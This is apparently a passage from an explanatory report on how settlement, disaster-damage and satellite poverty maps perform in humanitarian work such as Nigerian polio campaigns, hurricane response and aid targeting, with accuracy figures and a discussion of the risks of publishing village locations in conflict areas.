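GRID3 grew out of the mapping for these polio campaigns. Two studies had found that it helped vaccination teams cover more ground, and the Gates Foundation commissioned an independent evaluation of whether more children got vaccinated as a result. *Finagle's laws of information* (Alba, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that the evaluators could not show that more did. Polio coverage did not differ significantly between areas with and without GRID3's digital planning and tracking. Measles coverage rose slightly more in the states that used GRID3, but the evaluators could not link the rise to better population estimates.

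The maps may still have had an effect. The surveys that measured coverage drew their sample from official census areas, which left out the settlements that GRID3 had added, where the evaluators expected the largest benefit. The measles surveys also gave one figure per state, so the comparison had only 37 data points. A fairer test would also have sampled children from the newly mapped villages, and planners would have had to design it before the campaigns began.

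Even when nearly every listed settlement has coordinates, the estimate of how many children live there can be wrong. *Geospatial Settlement Data and Immunization Reach in Polio SIAs* (Shehu, Metiboba and colleagues, 2026) covers polio campaigns in four northern Nigerian states in 2024 and 2025. Between 92% and nearly 100% of the listed settlements had coordinates. Reported vaccinations came to 159% of the target number of children in Kebbi, 176% in Zamfara and 178% in Katsina. Only Sokoto's figure, 90%, was believable. If every vaccination in Katsina was genuine and no child was counted twice in a round, the target covered at most 56% of the children there.

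The 92% to 100% is the share of listed settlements that have coordinates. It is also easy to misread as the share of real settlements on the map, but a village missing from the list does not lower it.

Counting households can show how far off a vaccination target is. *Routine Immunization Microplanning Challenges and Opportunities in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* cites a count in Kaduna State, Nigeria, that found 84% more infants than the census-based estimate. But bad population figures don't explain every discrepancy. In Sokoto in 2016, official records showed that 69% of children had received the third dose of a combined vaccine, while an independent survey found 3%. The population figure would have to be 23 times too small to explain that gap by itself. *Comparison of Micro-Census Results for Magarya Ward* reports that a full count of one Sokoto ward, made with the help of satellite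 images, did not resolve the discrepancy.

### Damage maps after disasters

After an earthquake or storm, aid agencies want to know within hours which neighbourhoods to help first. Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab makes damage maps by having an analyst label some buildings in a new satellite image, training a model on that image alone, and applying it to existing building footprints. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes 31 such responses since 2023. The table gives their results and, for Turkey, those of an independent check, *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage* (Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder, 2025). The precision figures for Turkey are calculated from that study's counts.

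| Event and map | Precision | Recall | Checked against | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, Rolling Fork, Mississippi, March 2023 | 86% | 80% | Field survey | Under two hours per scene |
| Wildfire, Maui, August 2023 | 96% | 99% | Expert reading of images | Four hours after the image arrived |
| Hurricane Melissa, Black River, Jamaica, October 2025 | 82% | 96% | Expert reading of images | Hours to days |
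| Hurricane Melissa, Montego Bay, Jamaica | 71% | 86% | Expert reading of images | Hours to days |
| Cyclone Gezani, Toamasina, Madagascar, February 2026 | 79% | 97% | Expert reading of images | Hours to days |
| Turkish earthquakes, February 2023, health facilities, Microsoft map | 60% | 43% | Images for hospitals, ground reports for dialysis centres | Images from the first three days |
| Same facilities, map by Google and the World Food Programme | 75% | 43% | Same | Not given |

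"Hours to days" is the lab's general range for its responses, not a time for those particular events.

The Turkish check covered 25 hospitals and 13 dialysis centres. Only seven of the 38 had serious damage, and each map found three of them, so the true recall of either map could be anywhere from about 10% to 82%. Two people judged the hospital damage from satellite images. The Microsoft map found all three damaged hospitals and Google's found two. The Turkish Nephrological Institute supplied reports from the ground for the dialysis centres. Of the four damaged centres, the Microsoft map found none and Google's found one. With so few buildings, the lower recall for dialysis centres could be chance, but it is what one would expect if some damage is invisible from above. That possibility is a reason to be careful with the high scores in the table, most of which come from comparing a map with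 another reading of the same kind of image.

In six cases, one or both maps did not show damage to buildings that appeared to be completely destroyed. Robinson and colleagues explain that their method ignores rubble outside a building's outline, and they conclude that their maps tend to miss damage and rarely raise false alarms.

The newer results suggest the opposite tendency. In Black River, an estimated 62% of buildings were damaged. Together with the map's precision and recall, this implies that about a third of the undamaged buildings were wrongly flagged as damaged. The same calculation gives about a third in Montego Bay and Toamasina, compared with 6% of the undamaged facilities in Turkey. A relief agency therefore cannot apply one correction to every damage map. Marking every building in Black River as damaged would have given a precision of 62% and a recall of 100%, so the map's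 82% is less impressive than it looks.

False alarms can also look like recovery. When the lab mapped parts of Toamasina again in late March, many buildings it had classed as damaged in February appeared intact. Robinson and colleagues list repairs, clean-up, changes in visibility and model disagreement as possible reasons. About one in five of the February detections was wrong, so some of the apparent repairs probably never happened.

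Clouds hid 65,000 of the 110,000 building footprints in Black River. The lab's estimates of total damage also exclude buildings of 50 square metres or less, including many small homes. An agency that sent tents in proportion to those totals would give too few to neighbourhoods of small houses. Drones can fly below the clouds. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025) describes the first operational use of automated damage assessment from drone images, after its team had labelled 21,716 buildings from ten disasters.

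### Poverty maps and who would lose aid

Some aid programmes choose where to give aid based on poverty. Where surveys are scarce, researchers train models to predict household wealth from satellite images, and the resulting maps have helped direct aid in Togo, the DRC and Malawi. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023) tested the method in ten countries by comparing its predictions with survey data from places not used in training. It also simulated programmes that give aid to the poorest fifth of all places in a country, of its urban places only, or of its rural places only.

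| | Whole country | Urban areas only | Rural areas only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth | 0.71–0.83 | 0.51–0.74 | 0.40–0.82 |
| Share of the poorest fifth that the programme found | 54–71% | 46–65% | 38–73% |

The ranges cover the ten countries. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the map ranks places in exactly the right order. Much of the national accuracy seems to come from distinguishing towns, which are usually richer, from countryside, which is usually poorer. That is little help to a programme that works only in a city and needs to know which neighbourhoods are poor.

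In the national simulation, the rural share of aid in eight countries, including Nigeria, Kenya and India, was 1 to 5 percentage points lower than it would have been with survey data. Models tend to pull predictions towards the average, so poor villages look richer than they are. In the Philippines and the United States, the rural share was 2 to 3 points too high, probably because the model associated built-up land with wealth and missed poor city neighbourhoods. The study simulated these losses and does not document any real household losing aid.

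Setting separate cut-offs for urban and rural places largely corrected the shares when the researchers knew which places were urban, but did not help when they had to predict this from satellite images. They also split places at random between training and testing, so results would probably be worse in a country without its own survey.

Newer models have not removed the problem. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, trained a model on about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. It explained 75% of the variation in wealth, near the top of published results. But when it was used to sort neighbourhoods by a poverty line of 20 on a 100-point wealth scale, it wrongly placed 20% of the poor ones above the line and 13% of the others below it. The typical 90% error range was 28.7 points wide. Around the average score, that range runs from homes with basic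 floors and few possessions to homes with a television and a refrigerator.

One remedy is for an agency to rely on the map only where its estimates are clear. The agency skips neighbourhoods whose range of likely living standards lies well above the poverty line, gives aid directly where the range lies wholly below it, and surveys the rest. A small survey sets the ranges so that the agency wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of eligible neighbourhoods. In simulations, this delivered substantially more aid per eligible recipient than the other strategies tested. The ranges come from conformal prediction, which relies on survey data, so the guarantee does not extend to a conflict area that surveyors cannot enter. The guarantee also applies to neighbourhoods rather than households, so a poor family in a neighbourhood the agency skips would still get nothing.

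Adding mobile phone records to satellite data can help identify the poorest areas. Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, used satellite and phone data from 2013 to find Sri Lanka's 25 poorest administrative areas according to a census index of household assets. The combined model found 86% of them, compared with 69% for satellite data alone. Errors were 10.8% higher in small communities unlike their neighbours, such as a poor one surrounded by richer ones, and satellite-only models seemed especially prone to these errors.

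The asset index is an imperfect reference because it includes only 17 of the 25 areas with the highest official rates of consumption poverty, which measures what people can afford to consume. If both results apply to the same 25 areas, the model could be finding between 54% and 82% of the areas poorest by consumption.

### Missed people against wasted trips

Whether to visit a doubtful settlement depends on how likely it is to be inhabited and on how much worse it is to miss people than to waste a trip. If missing an inhabited village is as bad as wasting M trips, a visit is worthwhile when the chance that people live there is above:

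1 / (1 + M)

If missing an inhabited village is as bad as making ten wasted trips, a team should visit any settlement with more than a 9% chance of being inhabited. In Borno, 18% of the checked settlements marked as abandoned were inhabited. At that rate, skipping every settlement marked as abandoned would make sense only if missing a village were less bad than about 4.4 wasted trips. That would be hard to defend for a vaccination team on safe roads. In Borno, a trip could get people killed, so the choice was much less clear, and teams could reasonably have started with the settlements that looked inhabited and asked for newer images of the rest.

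Speed matters most when people may be trapped under buildings. A damage map with 71% precision that arrives the same day is useful for choosing which district to search first, but it is a poor basis for deciding weeks later which families get money to rebuild, because inspectors could have visited by then. Ramachandran and colleagues rated health facilities by the damage around them instead of by the damage to their own buildings. In Turkey, this raised recall from 43% to 71% for Microsoft's map and to 57% for Google's, but also produced more false alarms. They suggest using such maps early to find badly hit neighbourhoods with many health facilities, where temporary clinics may be needed.

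Mapmakers give similar advice about their own products. Robinson and colleagues say their damage maps help set priorities but do not replace field checks. Higgins and colleagues say their estimates should not replace counts of vaccinated children. Following such advice takes trained staff. In 2019, Nigeria's national primary health care agency had no certified specialists in geographic information systems, according to the WHO official at the African summit, and its polio emergency centre relied on WHO and the Gates Foundation for this work.

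### Publishing where people live in a conflict

A map made for vaccinators could also help armed groups find villages. The Borno map was especially sensitive because it showed which villages in insurgent-held areas were still inhabited. Insurgents could use such a map to find people to rob or recruit, and an army could treat the villages as enemy territory. One side in the conflict was already involved in the mapping, since security personnel led some of the vaccination teams and supplied the field checks. The danger is plausible, but Higgins and colleagues report no attack linked to the map. They do document wasted trips and undetected polio.

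Producers handle this risk differently. Google leaves conflict zones out of Open Buildings. The Borno data are not public because of licence restrictions on the images and on Nigeria's settlement data. Chamberlain and colleagues note that Ecopia's licence limits its African building data mostly to humanitarian use. In contrast, the population estimates for Kasaï-Oriental are public for cells of about one hectare, although insecurity hampered the survey there.

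Withholding a map also prevents independent researchers from looking for missing villages, and may leave small charities without access. A producer could reduce both problems by publishing population totals for large areas along with accuracy figures, and sharing exact locations only with organisations that agree to protect them. Even totals can be dangerous if an area contains only one or two villages, so the producer would need to merge such areas with their neighbours. Someone with local knowledge should make that decision, because they are more likely to know who might misuse the map.
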